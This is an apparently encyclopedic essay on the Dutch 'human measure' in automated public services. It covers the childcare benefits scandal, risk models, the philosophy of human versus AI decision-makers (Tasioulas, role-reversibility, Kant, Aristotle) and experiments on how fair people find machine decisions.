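# The human measure in public services run by AI

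## The human measure and how automation changed official decisions

The human measure (in Dutch, *menselijke maat*) is the demand that a public decision fit the circumstances of the person it affects, even when a general rule would lead to a different decision. The phrase became politically important because of a Dutch scandal in which the tax service drove thousands of families into debt over childcare benefits. Governments now use computer systems to grant benefits, select people for checks, assess needs and answer citizens' questions. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, are starting to take over whole procedures. Lawyers call a decision automated when a computer system produces the outcome and no person decides the case, or a person does so only nominally. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether automated decisions can meet the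 human measure, and about how often officials met it before automation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2005, Dutch parents who bought care from a registered centre or childminder could claim an income-based share of the cost from the state and had to pay the rest themselves. The tax service paid this allowance in advance, based on the parents' estimate for the coming year, and settled the difference afterwards. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the 2024 report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The cabinet chose the tax service because it could handle large numbers of cases and held income data, although ministers knew it was used to collecting money and had no experience with this group of people. The service handled about eight million allowances of all types a month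 and could not check them all, so it paid first and checked later. Wrong details from one year carried over automatically into the next, and some parents learned only years afterwards that they had to pay money back.

From December 2011, a new computer system calculated each allowance from the information the applicant had entered and turned draft awards into formal decisions once a month. Employees examined only the applications that a risk selection had flagged. One crude selection rule, which the tax service had borrowed from its work on turnover tax, treated anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year as high risk. In childcare, this rule flagged parents on the lowest incomes, because the state reimbursed the largest share of their costs.

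Between 2013 and 2019 the service also used a risk classification model. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, describes it in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) as a statistical program that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Nationality was one of the model's indicators until October 2018. The Tweede Kamer inquiry found that the service had not tested whether the indicators predicted misuse and had not corrected for bias. The selections reinforced themselves, so single mothers, people on low incomes and people of non-Dutch origin were checked repeatedly.

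Some of the best-known victims came under suspicion in a different way. In 2013 it emerged that a gang had brought people to the Netherlands to register as residents, claim housing and healthcare allowances, and leave. Under political pressure, the tax service set up a team to pursue "facilitators" of fraud, including childminding agencies. The team's eleventh case, known as CAF 11, concerned an agency in Eindhoven. According to the Venice Commission, the team assumed that 80 percent of the recipients were "bad" and 20 percent "good". In September 2014 managers decided to stop the allowances of the agency's customers as a group and told the parents to prove they were entitled to them, but the investigation found no fraud.

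Parents who failed a check then faced what the Dutch call the all-or-nothing approach. The childcare act required a written contract, and detailed regulations required it to include a signature, the child's date of birth and much else, but parliament had not decided what should happen when something was missing. In December 2009 an employee of the service wrote a memo on parents who had not paid their own share. The employee's first argument relied on a dictionary definition. The statute granted a "contribution towards" costs, which means a partial payment, so a parent who paid nothing could not be receiving one. The second argument was arithmetical. In an invented example, care costs €10,000, the state pays 90 percent and the parent never pays the remaining €1,000. The real cost is then €9,000, which gives an allowance of €8,100. But the parent does not pay the new remainder of €900 either,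 so the cost falls again, and so on until the allowance drops below €24, the minimum the service paid out.

This reasoning may hold for parents who paid nothing, but it fails for a parent who paid part of her share. If she paid €500 and the allowance covers 90% of costs, the allowance *A* satisfies *A* = 0.9 × (*A* + 500), which gives €4,500, not zero. The state's lawyer advised that each case needed an individual assessment, but that the service could defensibly set the allowance at zero provisionally and let parents prove their costs. The service set it at zero for everyone who could not show full payment. The judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted this reading in August 2011. From December 2012 it extended the reading to parents who had accounted for only some of their costs.

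That is how small errors became large debts. The parent in the example had to return the full €9,000. If the service had based her allowance on the €9,500 the childminder actually received, she would have owed €450. The service could go back five years, and some allowances were about €30,000 a year, so the total could exceed €100,000. An unsigned contract or a wrong date of birth could be enough to create such a debt. Parents owed the money even when the agency had made the mistake or committed the fraud.

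Two further practices made the debts harder to pay off or contest. The service labelled some parents as showing "intent or gross negligence", which denied them the right to an affordable repayment plan. For a time, its instructions were to apply this label to everyone who owed more than €3,000, without further investigation. The Venice Commission reports that 25,000 to 35,000 people received the label between 2012 and 2019, and that it was unjustified in 94 percent of cases. Parents who objected often waited far longer than the six weeks the procedure allowed, sometimes eighteen months, and the service regularly decided without hearing them.

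As early as August 2009, an internal memo recorded that staff sensed something was wrong but were not allowed to depart from their work instructions. The district court in Rotterdam rejected the all-or-nothing approach several times, but the Council of State overturned each ruling on appeal. In March 2017 an internal legal adviser sent management a memo warning about CAF 11, to no effect. Parliament did not receive the full text of that memo until December 2020. After a complaint by a lawyer for some of the parents, the National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 that the service had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and began to apply the principle of proportionality, under which the harm a decision does must not outweigh its purpose.

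A first parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the tax service, the legislator and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the next month. In its response, the Dutch government spoke of a "black page" in its history. The Council of Europe's press release *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) called the failings serious and systemic but added that the mechanisms of the rule of law did eventually work. The later Tweede Kamer inquiry, however, concluded that the same thing could happen again tomorrow. The Venice Commission's conclusion is not very reassuring, because almost ten years passed between the memo of 2009 and the ruling of 2019.

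### How much of the harm came from software

Outside the Netherlands, people often cite the affair as the standard example of a harmful algorithm. The software did do harm by exposing some groups to more checks than others, and it did so directly in the case of nationality. The model also could not distinguish likely fraud from likely mistakes, and officials treated everyone it picked out like a fraudster. But apart from carrying old errors forward, the software did not determine how much a parent owed.

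Even if the model had been perfectly fair and had selected parents evenly across the population, those parents would still have lost a year's allowance over a missing signature. If recovery had been proportionate but the model just as biased, a parent who had received €450 too much would have owed €450, though the discrimination and the strain of repeated checks would have remained.

The size of the debts resulted from both the statute and how it was interpreted. Under Article 26 of the act, a parent owed "the entire amount of the recovery". The advisory division of the Council of State had urged parliament to include a hardship clause, which lets an authority depart from a rule when its effect would be unreasonably harsh. The Council for the Judiciary, which speaks for the Dutch courts, had warned that such a clause would lead to frequent appeals. Parliament passed a version so narrow that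 it was of little use. The Venice Commission thought the law's lack of discretion could be called the root cause, but added that the authorities had chosen the all-or-nothing approach and that other readings were possible. The 2019 ruling strongly supports this second point, since the court reached the opposite result on the same text.

Anti-fraud policy led the service to check more claimants intensively. The service had promised that its fraud work would bring in €25 million a year. When it fell short, it put 2,000 more claimants under intensive checks, and it took the staff for these checks from the department that handled objections.

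For years, Norway's welfare administration refused people benefits, reclaimed money and helped send some of them to prison because it had misread European law on stays abroad. Prosecutors and courts relied on the same misreading, and the error spread without any risk model. Similarly, in the Dutch case, a ban on risk models would have removed the discrimination from the selections but left the debts in place. Putting a human official in charge of every recovery would also have changed little if the official still had to follow the work instruction.

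### What *menselijke maat* came to mean

In February 2021 another parliamentary committee, which had studied public agencies more broadly, concluded that the government had lost sight of the *menselijke maat*, partly because it was torn between serving citizens and hunting for fraud. The phrase then became common in Dutch politics, and its meaning broadened. It can refer to the outcome, such as a debt in proportion to the error or an exception for an unforeseen case. It can also refer to treatment, such as a telephone number that a person answers or a hearing before the decision, or to the rules themselves. The Tweede Kamer inquiry wrote that the state should not demand the impossible of anyone and should ask whether people can actually do what a rule requires. It added that equality also means treating unequal cases unequally, in proportion to the difference between them. The government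 drafted a bill to strengthen citizens' protection in general administrative law.

In its core sense, the human measure is about how well a decision fits a person. It does not by itself require a human to make the decision. The affair shows why these two demands need separate arguments, because humans wrote the memo, the instructions and the judgments.

Ranchordás (2024), in *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, agrees with much of the complaint. In her account, digital government treats the citizens who most need public services as data points and overlooks that people make mistakes and do not always have their lives in order. She discusses the affair alongside Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts. But she argues that tailor-made solutions should stay exceptional, because large-scale use of exceptions and case-by-case decisions would conflict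 with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law. Her objection has force, because an official with discretion can spare one parent and not the next, and neither may ever learn that they were treated differently.

### Rules, discretion and where the choices went

Lawyers describe this tension as one between rules and standards. A rule fixes the outcome in advance, for example by granting an allowance to anyone with an income below a set sum. A standard leaves the outcome to judgement, for example by allowing relief in cases of reasonable hardship. Rules are easy to apply and predict, but they give bad results in cases their drafters did not foresee. Standards can cover such cases, but they take more work to apply and their outcomes are less certain. Discretion is the freedom the law leaves an official to choose between outcomes in a particular case, and standards usually leave more of it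 than rules do.

The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic defence of deciding by rule. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he described modern bureaucracy as administration "without regard for persons". The official applies calculable rules and keeps love, hatred and favour out of the work. The alternative Weber had in mind was rule by patrons, where a person's rank and connections settled the case. Under the human measure, an official should still ignore whose cousin the applicant is, but should take into account that her childminder forged the invoices. However, an official who may look into an applicant's circumstances will often learn about her connections too.

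While Weber described an ideal, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky described how officials work in practice. His *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about teachers, police officers, welfare caseworkers and other public employees who deal with citizens directly and decide their cases. These street-level officials have too many clients, too little time and conflicting instructions, so they invent routines to cope. Lipsky argued that these routines, added together, are the policy that citizens actually experience. The officials' discretion can help or harm the human measure. It lets a caseworker see that a rule makes no sense for the family in front of her, but it also lets her favour clients who are easy to help and put off those who are not.

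Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, Dutch scholars of public administration, argued in 2002 that computers were taking this discretion away from caseworkers. They studied the agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands and described a change in three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, the caseworker decides. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the caseworker fills in fixed forms, and the software steers or limits the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides ordinary cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff build the system, manage it or explain it to the public.

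Automated decisions still involve discretion. A statute may refer to people "living together", and someone has to turn that into conditions a computer can test, such as a shared address for a certain number of months. Whoever does so settles thousands of borderline cases at once, without meeting the people involved and often without the scrutiny a regulation would receive. Zouridis and Bovens returned to the subject with Marlies van Eck in *Automated discretion*, which examines how street-level discretion changes when governments hand their tasks to information technology.

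The childcare affair mostly fits this account. Staff in 2009 had already lost the freedom to act on what they saw, and the most damaging choice had moved to people above them. But that choice was made in a memo and a work instruction, and no programmer made it. Lawyers and managers, as well as system designers, gain discretion when caseworkers lose it.

### Three ways a machine reaches a decision

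The kind of system also affects how much room is left for the individual case. A program of fixed rules applies conditions that people have written in advance, such as paying a certain percentage if the applicant's income is below a set amount and the childminder is registered. The same input always gives the same output, and a specialist can trace every step. The Dutch program that calculated allowances worked this way. Such a program can apply only rules, so its makers must first convert any standard into rules, and it will mishandle a case they wrote no condition for.

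To build a statistical risk score, developers feed a program thousands of old case files, each marked with its result, and the program works out which features tended to go with which result. The program then gives each new applicant a score, and the agency takes action when the score is above a threshold it has set. The score shows how people with similar recorded features turned out, but not why this applicant's form has a gap. If officials checked some groups more often in the past, the old files will overstate those groups' errors.

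A large language model is an AI system trained on text to read and write ordinary language. It writes an answer piece by piece, estimating what should come next from its training and the text so far. An agency can give it the statute, the file and a mother's letter about a missing signature, and ask whether recovery would be unreasonably harsh, without first converting that standard into a rule. However, rewording the letter may change the outcome, and the reasons the model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. An agent is such a model with tools to look up records, request documents and send the decision.

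People still exercise discretion when official decisions are automated. With fixed rules, the people who write the conditions exercise it, and with a risk score, those who choose the past case files, the features and the threshold do. With a language model, the company that trained the model and the agency that writes its instructions share that discretion, which makes it harder to say who chose what.

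The debate about these systems relies on several other terms, some of which sound alike in everyday speech.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Equity | Correcting a general rule where applying it would defeat its purpose or work injustice in a case it did not foresee |
| Mercy | Treating someone less harshly than justice allows, out of concern for that person |
| Answerability | A decision-maker's standing to be asked for reasons and to take personal responsibility |
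| Contestability | The practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision as wrong and have it changed |
| Recourse | The ability to get a different outcome by changing one's own circumstances, without claiming that the decision was wrong |
| Human review | A check of a machine's output by a person, before or after it takes effect |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it |
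| Noise | Unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases |

### Three rights to be wrong

Critics of automated government sometimes defend a "right to be wrong". The phrase covers three claims that are easy to run together.

The most modest claim is that the state should let citizens correct good-faith errors, meaning honest mistakes as opposed to fraud, without ruin or disgrace. The Tweede Kamer inquiry is largely about cases where the state denied people this chance. It found that the line between mistakes and fraud had disappeared from both law and practice, and not only in childcare. Under a welfare fraud act of 2013, someone who did not immediately report all the right details after a partner's death could have to repay the full amount, plus a fine of the same size.

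A citizen's freedom to act wrongly is different from forgiveness for an honest mistake. The claim is that others should leave her room to act wrongly on purpose, for example by spending her money foolishly or by breaking a rule and answering for it afterwards. A system that made every breach impossible in advance would leave no honest mistakes to forgive, and it would also abolish this freedom.

The last claim belongs to a people, not an individual. An electorate and its parliament have the authority to make bad decisions, and a government that carried out only the good ones would not be democratic. Dutch members of parliament used this authority when they passed the allowances act without a workable hardship clause, despite a clear warning. Defending this authority means accepting that officials or machines will carry out some harsh laws until voters, courts or parliament step in. In the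 childcare affair, the parents' claim to have honest mistakes forgiven conflicted with that authority for years, and parliament did not enact a general hardship clause until 2020.

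## The case that people are owed a decision by a human being

Suppose a caseworker and a computer program would cut a mother's benefit by the same amount, for the same reason and with the same risk of error. Some lawyers and philosophers believe that the state still owes her a decision by the caseworker, so more accurate software would not resolve their objection. They also reject the test proposed by the American law professor Eugene Volokh, who would accept an AI judge once its opinions persuade a panel of experts as well as a human judge's do.

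The legal philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, gives a detailed defence of the human decision. He points out that people care about how a decision is made as well as what it is. Someone choosing a life partner has reason to make her own choice, even if a benevolent government analyst would choose better. The comparison is limited because the mother does not decide her own benefit, whether a person or an AI does. Tasioulas still has to show what she gains when another person decides it.

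### Plato's two doctors

Tasioulas starts from a passage in Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors who treat other slaves rush from patient to patient, prescribing what trial and error has taught them without explaining the illness or listening to the patient. A doctor who treats free citizens studies where the disease came from, discusses it with the patient and the patient's friends, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. The patient takes part in the cure, and the doctor may learn something too.

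Tasioulas compares the slave doctor to a machine-learning system, which learns patterns from many past cases. But both of Plato's doctors are human, and the bad one resembles an overworked caseworker. Tasioulas answers that the slave doctor fails to do something he could have done, whereas a machine is unable to do it.

He limits the argument to appellate judges, who apply the law to a given set of facts, and to AI that replaces them instead of assisting them. He also considers only the rule of law, in the narrow sense that rules should be general, public, clear and stable, and that officials should follow them. He chose this standard because it suits machines best, since they do not get tired or take bribes. In his view, the rule of law matters mainly because it respects people's ability to weigh reasons and act on them. A person can plan around a rule only if officials later decide her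 case by that rule. He argues that machine judges weaken this respect in three ways, which concern explanation, answerability and reciprocity.

Staff in a benefits office handle far more cases than appeal court judges do, often with uncertain facts, and have less freedom in deciding them. Some of Tasioulas's points apply fully to such an office, while others hardly apply.

### What an explanation has to do

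His argument about explanation has four steps, each of which assumes that the system has passed the one before.

The first step is to establish whether anyone can get an explanation. A company may keep its program secret to protect its property, and an agency may do so because it fears people will game it. With some machine-learning systems, even the makers cannot explain a particular result. In a benefits office this problem mostly concerns risk scores, because an agency does not want fraudsters to learn how to avoid checks. Programs that follow fixed rules pass this step because specialists can trace how they work.

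The second step is that an ordinary person must be able to understand the explanation, because one that only specialists can follow is little use to a claimant. Decisions made by fixed rules can meet this requirement too. A letter can tell a parent that her allowance fell because she earned €3,000 more than she estimated. Human officials also write incomprehensible letters, and an agency can make its letters clearer without changing who decides.

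The third step is harder to satisfy, because the explanation must also justify the decision. Researchers once found that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on whether there was snow in the picture. Tasioulas also mentions Lex Machina, which apparently predicts American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using data such as the names of the judges and law firms. Such data may produce good forecasts, but no court could tell a company that it lost because of the law firm it hired. A risk score has the same defect if an agency uses it to decide what someone is entitled to, but it may be an acceptable reason to check that person's file, provided the features behind the score are not discriminatory.

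Finally, the justification must have helped to produce the decision. A program might reach its result in one way and then generate a respectable legal argument for it, and sometimes a separate system writes the argument. Tasioulas calls this a "fool's gold" reason. It is also a problem in practice, because if the stated reason had no effect on the result, a mother who proves it wrong has no ground to expect a different result. This objection applies especially to large language models, since they write persuasive reasons easily.

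People also invent reasons after the fact. Tasioulas anticipates the complaint that he compares real machines with ideal judges, and he concedes that human minds can be opaque. He replies that people interpret one another through a shared human nature, and that a human judge at least might live up to the ideal. That possibility was little help to parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, where a decision could pass all four steps and still ruin someone. An official could have told a parent, truthfully and in plain words, that she had to repay everything because she had not shown that she had paid her own share in full. That was the actual cause of the decision, and until 2019 the highest court accepted it as a legal justification.

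The argument is a good reason to prefer machines whose decisions can be explained, and to keep opaque ones away from decisions about entitlement. It does not show that a human must decide, because a program of fixed rules can produce better explanations than many officials give. Tasioulas accepts that older, rule-based AI might solve the problem, and his next argument is meant to apply even if it does.

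### Answering for a system and answering for a decision

A judge can commit herself to following the law and to her view of what it requires in a particular case. Because she could have decided otherwise, she can take responsibility for her ruling, and the losing party can hold her to account. Tasioulas calls this answerability and thinks it valuable in itself. A litigant who expects to lose may still want a day in court, and may respect a judge whose ruling she thinks wrong. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would choose an algorithm herself but reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge, even knowing that the human might make more errors.

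The obvious objection is that people are responsible for a machine's decisions too, because someone chose the training data and the type of model, and someone decided to use the system. Tasioulas calls this a vitally important point, but he thinks these people answer for something else. A judge answers to one person for one decision, while designers answer to everyone the system affects, as a group, for a tool whose individual results they often did not foresee. If a system is right in 98 cases out of 100, its designers can honestly defend it as a whole without being able to justify the other two decisions to the people affected.

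That distinction is the strongest part of his case, but in a benefits office it also counts against many human decisions. A parent who asked a Dutch tax employee for reasons in 2009 could only have heard the work instruction repeated. Much like software designers, the managers behind the instruction answered for a general policy and had not looked at her file. For the kind of decision Tasioulas has in mind, she needed an official who knew her case and had the authority to decide it differently, not just an employee's name on the letter.

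No agency could provide that for the eight million allowances the Dutch service handled each month, and most people would not want to wait for it. The argument is much more convincing for decisions that accuse someone, such as the Dutch label of "intent or gross negligence". Such an accusation should come from somebody who has looked at the evidence and is prepared to defend the accusation to the person accused. Tasioulas expects the answer to vary with the area of law, the values at stake and the resources available, and he does not claim his argument rules out AI judges everywhere.

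### Judgement between equals

Tasioulas uses "reciprocity" to mean that citizens and officials recognise each other as people who can reason. A citizen guides her conduct by a rule, and an official who also understands the rule applies it to her. At a trial the parties argue their case, and the judge gives reasons that show she considered their arguments. A jury extends this relationship to ordinary citizens. A machine cannot take the official's place in the relationship, because it does not follow the law out of commitment.

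Little of this relationship existed in the childcare affair. Parliament had never decided on a penalty for a missing signature, so parents could hardly have planned around one, and the tax service often ruled on their objections without a hearing. Clearer rules and a proper hearing would have repaired much of the damage to reciprocity, whether or not a computer had calculated the allowance.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) appeal to a different kind of equality, arguing that in a democracy those who judge should be exposed to the same kind of judgement. They do not rely on the usual defence of human judgement, that people catch errors machines miss, because they expect it to weaken as the technology improves. A juror judges a fellow member of a self-governing community and may one day be a defendant, which gives judging what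 they call a "there but for the grace of god" quality. A machine can never stand trial, so they joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that being exposed to judgement in this way makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated.

The idea of role-reversal suits a jury better than a tax office. A Dutch official with young children could have claimed the same childcare allowance and forgotten the same signature, so in principle the roles were reversible. But the risk model used nationality, so an official with a Dutch passport was not as likely to be checked as a foreign parent. Officials with secure salaries may also find it hard to imagine a debt they could never repay. Many human decisions about poor people fail the test if role-reversal has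 to be realistic, and if it only has to be possible, it is hard to see how much protection it gives.

In a reply, *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that human judges should be exposed to their own kind of judgement, but treats this as a means to other ends. For instance, people who make rules for others but escape them may be careless or cruel, and exposure discourages that. A machine has no comfortable position to protect, and a legislature might secure considerate treatment by other means, such as strict limits on penalties. Role-reversal could then be necessary for human judges but not for AI ones. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also argues more generally that when a new technology is introduced, people should check whether a formal safeguard and its purpose still go together, even if they always have.

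The reply works if role-reversal is valuable for its effects, but it works less well if judgement by one's equals is part of what self-government means, because a limit on penalties cannot replace such judgement. Most democracies, however, already let professional judges and officials decide nearly everything, so role-reversal seems to support keeping juries and lay panels rather than a general right to a human caseworker. Afrouzi still opposes AI judges, but on a different ground. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) argues that a valid decision needs a rationale and that a statistical correlation is not one, which is close to Tasioulas's third step.

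### Being treated as an object

Critics often put the case in terms of dignity. They draw on Immanuel Kant, who held in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. On this view, a person is someone who can act for reasons and ask others for theirs. They argue that a state treats people as objects when it uses a system that sorts them by their data, because the system does not treat anything they say as a reason. Melanie Fink, a specialist in European law, makes a related complaint in Leiden University's *Creating space for dignity and empathy*. She calls it "dehumanising" to reduce the complexity of a life to a series of data, and gives the profiling of Dutch benefit claimants as an example. She also thinks a properly reasoned decision can help someone feel seen or heard.

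Kant's principle forbids treating people merely as means, and processing them as data does not always do that. A system that pays child benefit automatically each month also processes people as data, and hardly anyone feels degraded by it. The agency uses the parents' data to give them what they are entitled to, and they can write to it if something is wrong. The Kantian objection becomes plausible when the agency takes something away from someone or accuses her, and no one will consider her answer. Even then, a machine decision does not make her less of a person. Tamez and Symons, who write about the dignity of the judiciary, point out that others can disrespect a human being's intrinsic dignity but cannot diminish it. The wrong would be the disrespect, and the people who set up the procedure would be responsible for it.

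A familiar objection is that paper bureaucracy did all this long before computers. Clerks reduced lives to entries on forms, and the impersonal administration that Weber defended ran on paper. Human contact doesn't guarantee recognition either. According to van Grunsven, in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral…*, people see some people less readily than others as persons who deserve a response, and neurotypical people often have this difficulty with autistic people. A claimant whose manner puts a caseworker off may be treated more fairly if the decision is based only on paperwork.

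The objection shows that people were treated this way before computers, but the treatment can still be wrong. Defenders can also point out that a clerk may notice that a family is in trouble. Some Dutch employees did notice, but they had no power to act. The Kantian argument therefore counts against rigid human administration as well as rigid software. It supports a right to have one's reasons considered by somebody who can act on them, which is narrower than a right never to receive an automated decision.

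Kant's views also only partly support the human measure. Tasioulas notes that Kant called equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard" and, with a narrow exception, thought it highly unjust to show offenders mercy. A Kantian can insist that officials give people reasons and still refuse to bend a rule for them.

### Whether people find machine decisions less fair

These arguments depend on the premise that people lose something when a machine decides, and researchers have tested whether people agree. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments with American participants. In the first, 1,710 people read about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, release on bail or a shorter sentence for manslaughter, and who was always refused. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing,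 and whether anyone could understand how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58. Judging by the standard errors in the article, these gaps are roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, so the difference is clear but modest. The type of case mattered much more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it, since participants rated the human sentencing procedure 1.4 points fairer than the human refund procedure.

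In the second experiment, a hearing added 0.29 points and an understandable decision 0.30. An algorithm that offered both scored about the same as a human judge who offered neither, which the researchers call "algorithmic offsetting". But both features raised human judges' ratings by about as much, so a human who offered both would still have scored higher. Offsetting closes the gap only if the algorithm offers something the human procedure lacks, which could well happen in benefits offices, where staff have little time for hearings.

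Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, studied cases closer to those a benefits office handles. They asked 4,250 Germans about a refugee's request to move near his sister, a mother's application for a daycare place and a student's application for a master's course. Participants saw either no reasons, an empty reference to the applicable regulations, the general criteria, or an explanation of how the criteria applied to this applicant. The explanation specific to the applicant improved perceived fairness most. It helped automated decisions more than human ones, and in some cases it practically closed the gap between them.

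The American experiments had found no such extra benefit for machines. One possible explanation is that the American participants read only that the decision followed a flowchart anyone could check, whereas the Germans saw reasons about the applicant. People may want evidence that the decision-maker considered the particular case. However, Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves rather than taking them from a working system. Participants could not know whether such reasons would have produced the decision, so they might have been just as pleased with reasons that did not, which Tasioulas calls fool's gold.

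In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration. When a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, the fairness gap between human and AI decisions disappeared, even if the review was minimal. The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. They warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal check makes a flawed system look legitimate.

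A smaller experiment, reported in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), came closer to measuring respect. The researchers told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI system or both together. Participants rated AI judges lower on the fairness of the procedure and on "interactional" fairness, which concerns how a decision-maker treats people. They rated joint decisions much like human ones. If the groups were equal, each had about ninety people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between joint and human decisions.

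The kind of task matters as well. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that people judged humans and algorithms similarly on mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but found algorithms less fair for hiring and evaluating staff and described machine evaluation as dehumanising. Calculating an allowance is more like scheduling, while deciding whether a parent was grossly negligent is more like evaluating staff, because it involves judging her conduct.

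### Whether a felt insult shows a real wrong

Tasioulas takes the offenders' wish for a human judge as a sign of a genuine value. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise*, mostly treat such feelings as resistance that reformers must take into account. The feeling alone cannot show which view is right, because a century ago many litigants would have felt insulted to have a woman as their judge, and they had no valid complaint.

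What people object to also matters. In the 2022 bail experiment, Chen and colleagues estimated how much of the gap in fairness ratings came from different beliefs about the two decision-makers. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent. The belief that the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and the belief that John had a voice for only 2 percent. These estimates assume that nothing else influenced both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, which is a strong assumption that nobody can check. If they are roughly right, most participants were worried about a careless decision, not an affront to John's dignity, and evidence that a system was accurate might change their minds. Together the four beliefs account for about 70 percent of the gap, which leaves some room for an objection to machines as such.

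All these participants were also reading about someone else. A person who has just lost her own benefit may react differently. The offenders in Dhami's report suggest this, but reported conversations are weak evidence.

Public feeling still matters to a government, because people who think a procedure is unfair are less inclined to obey the law. But this reason would justify employing a human who glances at the screen and approves everything, since the 2026 experiments suggest that such a person satisfies most of the public. Tasioulas could not accept this arrangement, because a reviewer who has not considered the case cannot answer for the decision. The Black liberal participants who remained partly unconvinced may have understood the arrangement better than those it reassured. Someone can also suffer the wrong Tasioulas describes without feeling insulted, if an official's signature on a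 letter makes her believe the official read her file.

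## The case for officials who can make exceptions

An official who must follow the work instruction can do little for a claimant, even after reading the whole file. Some defenders of the human measure therefore care more about whether the decision-maker may depart from the rule than about who decides. Their oldest argument comes from Aristotle.

### Why general rules fail

In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that equity is part of justice and corrects the law. This explains how the just and the equitable can both be good even though they sometimes lead to different decisions. Every law is general, but on some matters no general statement is correct. The legislator therefore writes a rule that is right for most cases, knowing that it will be wrong for some. When the general wording gives the wrong result in a particular case, the person deciding it should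 fill the gap as the legislator would have done if present. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler used in the Lesbian style of masonry, which bends to the shape of each stone.

When a law doesn't fit a case, Aristotle blames neither the law nor the lawgiver, because human affairs vary too much for any wording to cover them. Better drafting can reduce the number of unforeseen cases but can't eliminate them. *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice* explains that Aristotle sees legal justice as the kind of justice suited to doing law, and as falling short of justice in the full sense.

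This gives an official only limited freedom, because she fills gaps in the law according to the lawmaker's purpose, not her own opinion. A Dutch official who asked what parliament would have wanted done about a missing signature could hardly have concluded that the parent should lose a year's allowance. But if lawmakers foresaw a hardship and accepted it, as the Dutch parliament may have done when it passed its narrow hardship clause, the official has no gap to fill.

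### Kant's objection

Kant agreed that "the strictest right is the greatest injustice" but would not let civil courts enforce equity. *Equity in Kantian Morality* (Madden, 2025) discusses his two examples. In one, business partners agree to share their profits equally, and one of them then contributes more than the others. In the other, inflation makes an agreed wage unfair before the employer pays it. Kant thought the partner who contributed more and the employee had a real claim to more money. But a judge has no definite way to work out how much, so a court that forced the other side to pay would be imposing its own estimate. Kant left such claims to the other side's conscience.

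Officials do face this measurement problem. An official who finds a debt too harsh must still decide whether to halve it or cut it to a tenth. In other cases the facts determine the amount, as they did for the Dutch parent who was overpaid by €450.

Kant also made an exception for claims against the state, where, Madden reports, he held that a judge "may and should listen to equity". Most disputes over benefits are such claims, and only the people who act for the state can bring conscience to its decisions. On Madden's reading, equity also had a place in judging someone who acted on an honest misunderstanding, as many people do when they fill in a form wrongly.

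Kant, who was stricter about mercy, held that a ruler could pardon only wrongs against himself, because pardoning crimes that subjects committed against one another would wrong the victims. An overpaid benefit has no private victim, so waiving the debt comes close to what Kant allowed, though taxpayers may object that the money is theirs.

### One fine and two reasons to waive it

Suppose a father receives €1,000 a month in benefits and must report any new income in his household. If he does not, he has to repay the benefit and pay a fine of the same size. His partner starts a job in the same week that an accident leaves him unconscious in hospital for a month. After he recovers he remembers the duty, but he keeps quiet for two more months because the family is behind on the rent. His daughter has died by the time the agency finds out and demands €3,000 in benefits and €3,000 in fines.

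Equity is a reason to cancel €1,000 of the fine. The legislature wanted to deter people from hiding income, and an unconscious man cannot be hiding it. If the drafters had thought of such a case, they would have excluded it. The father deserves the other €2,000, because he knew the rule and broke it. An official might still waive that part because it would fall on a grieving family. This would be mercy, because she would be acting out of concern for him, whatever the purpose of the law.

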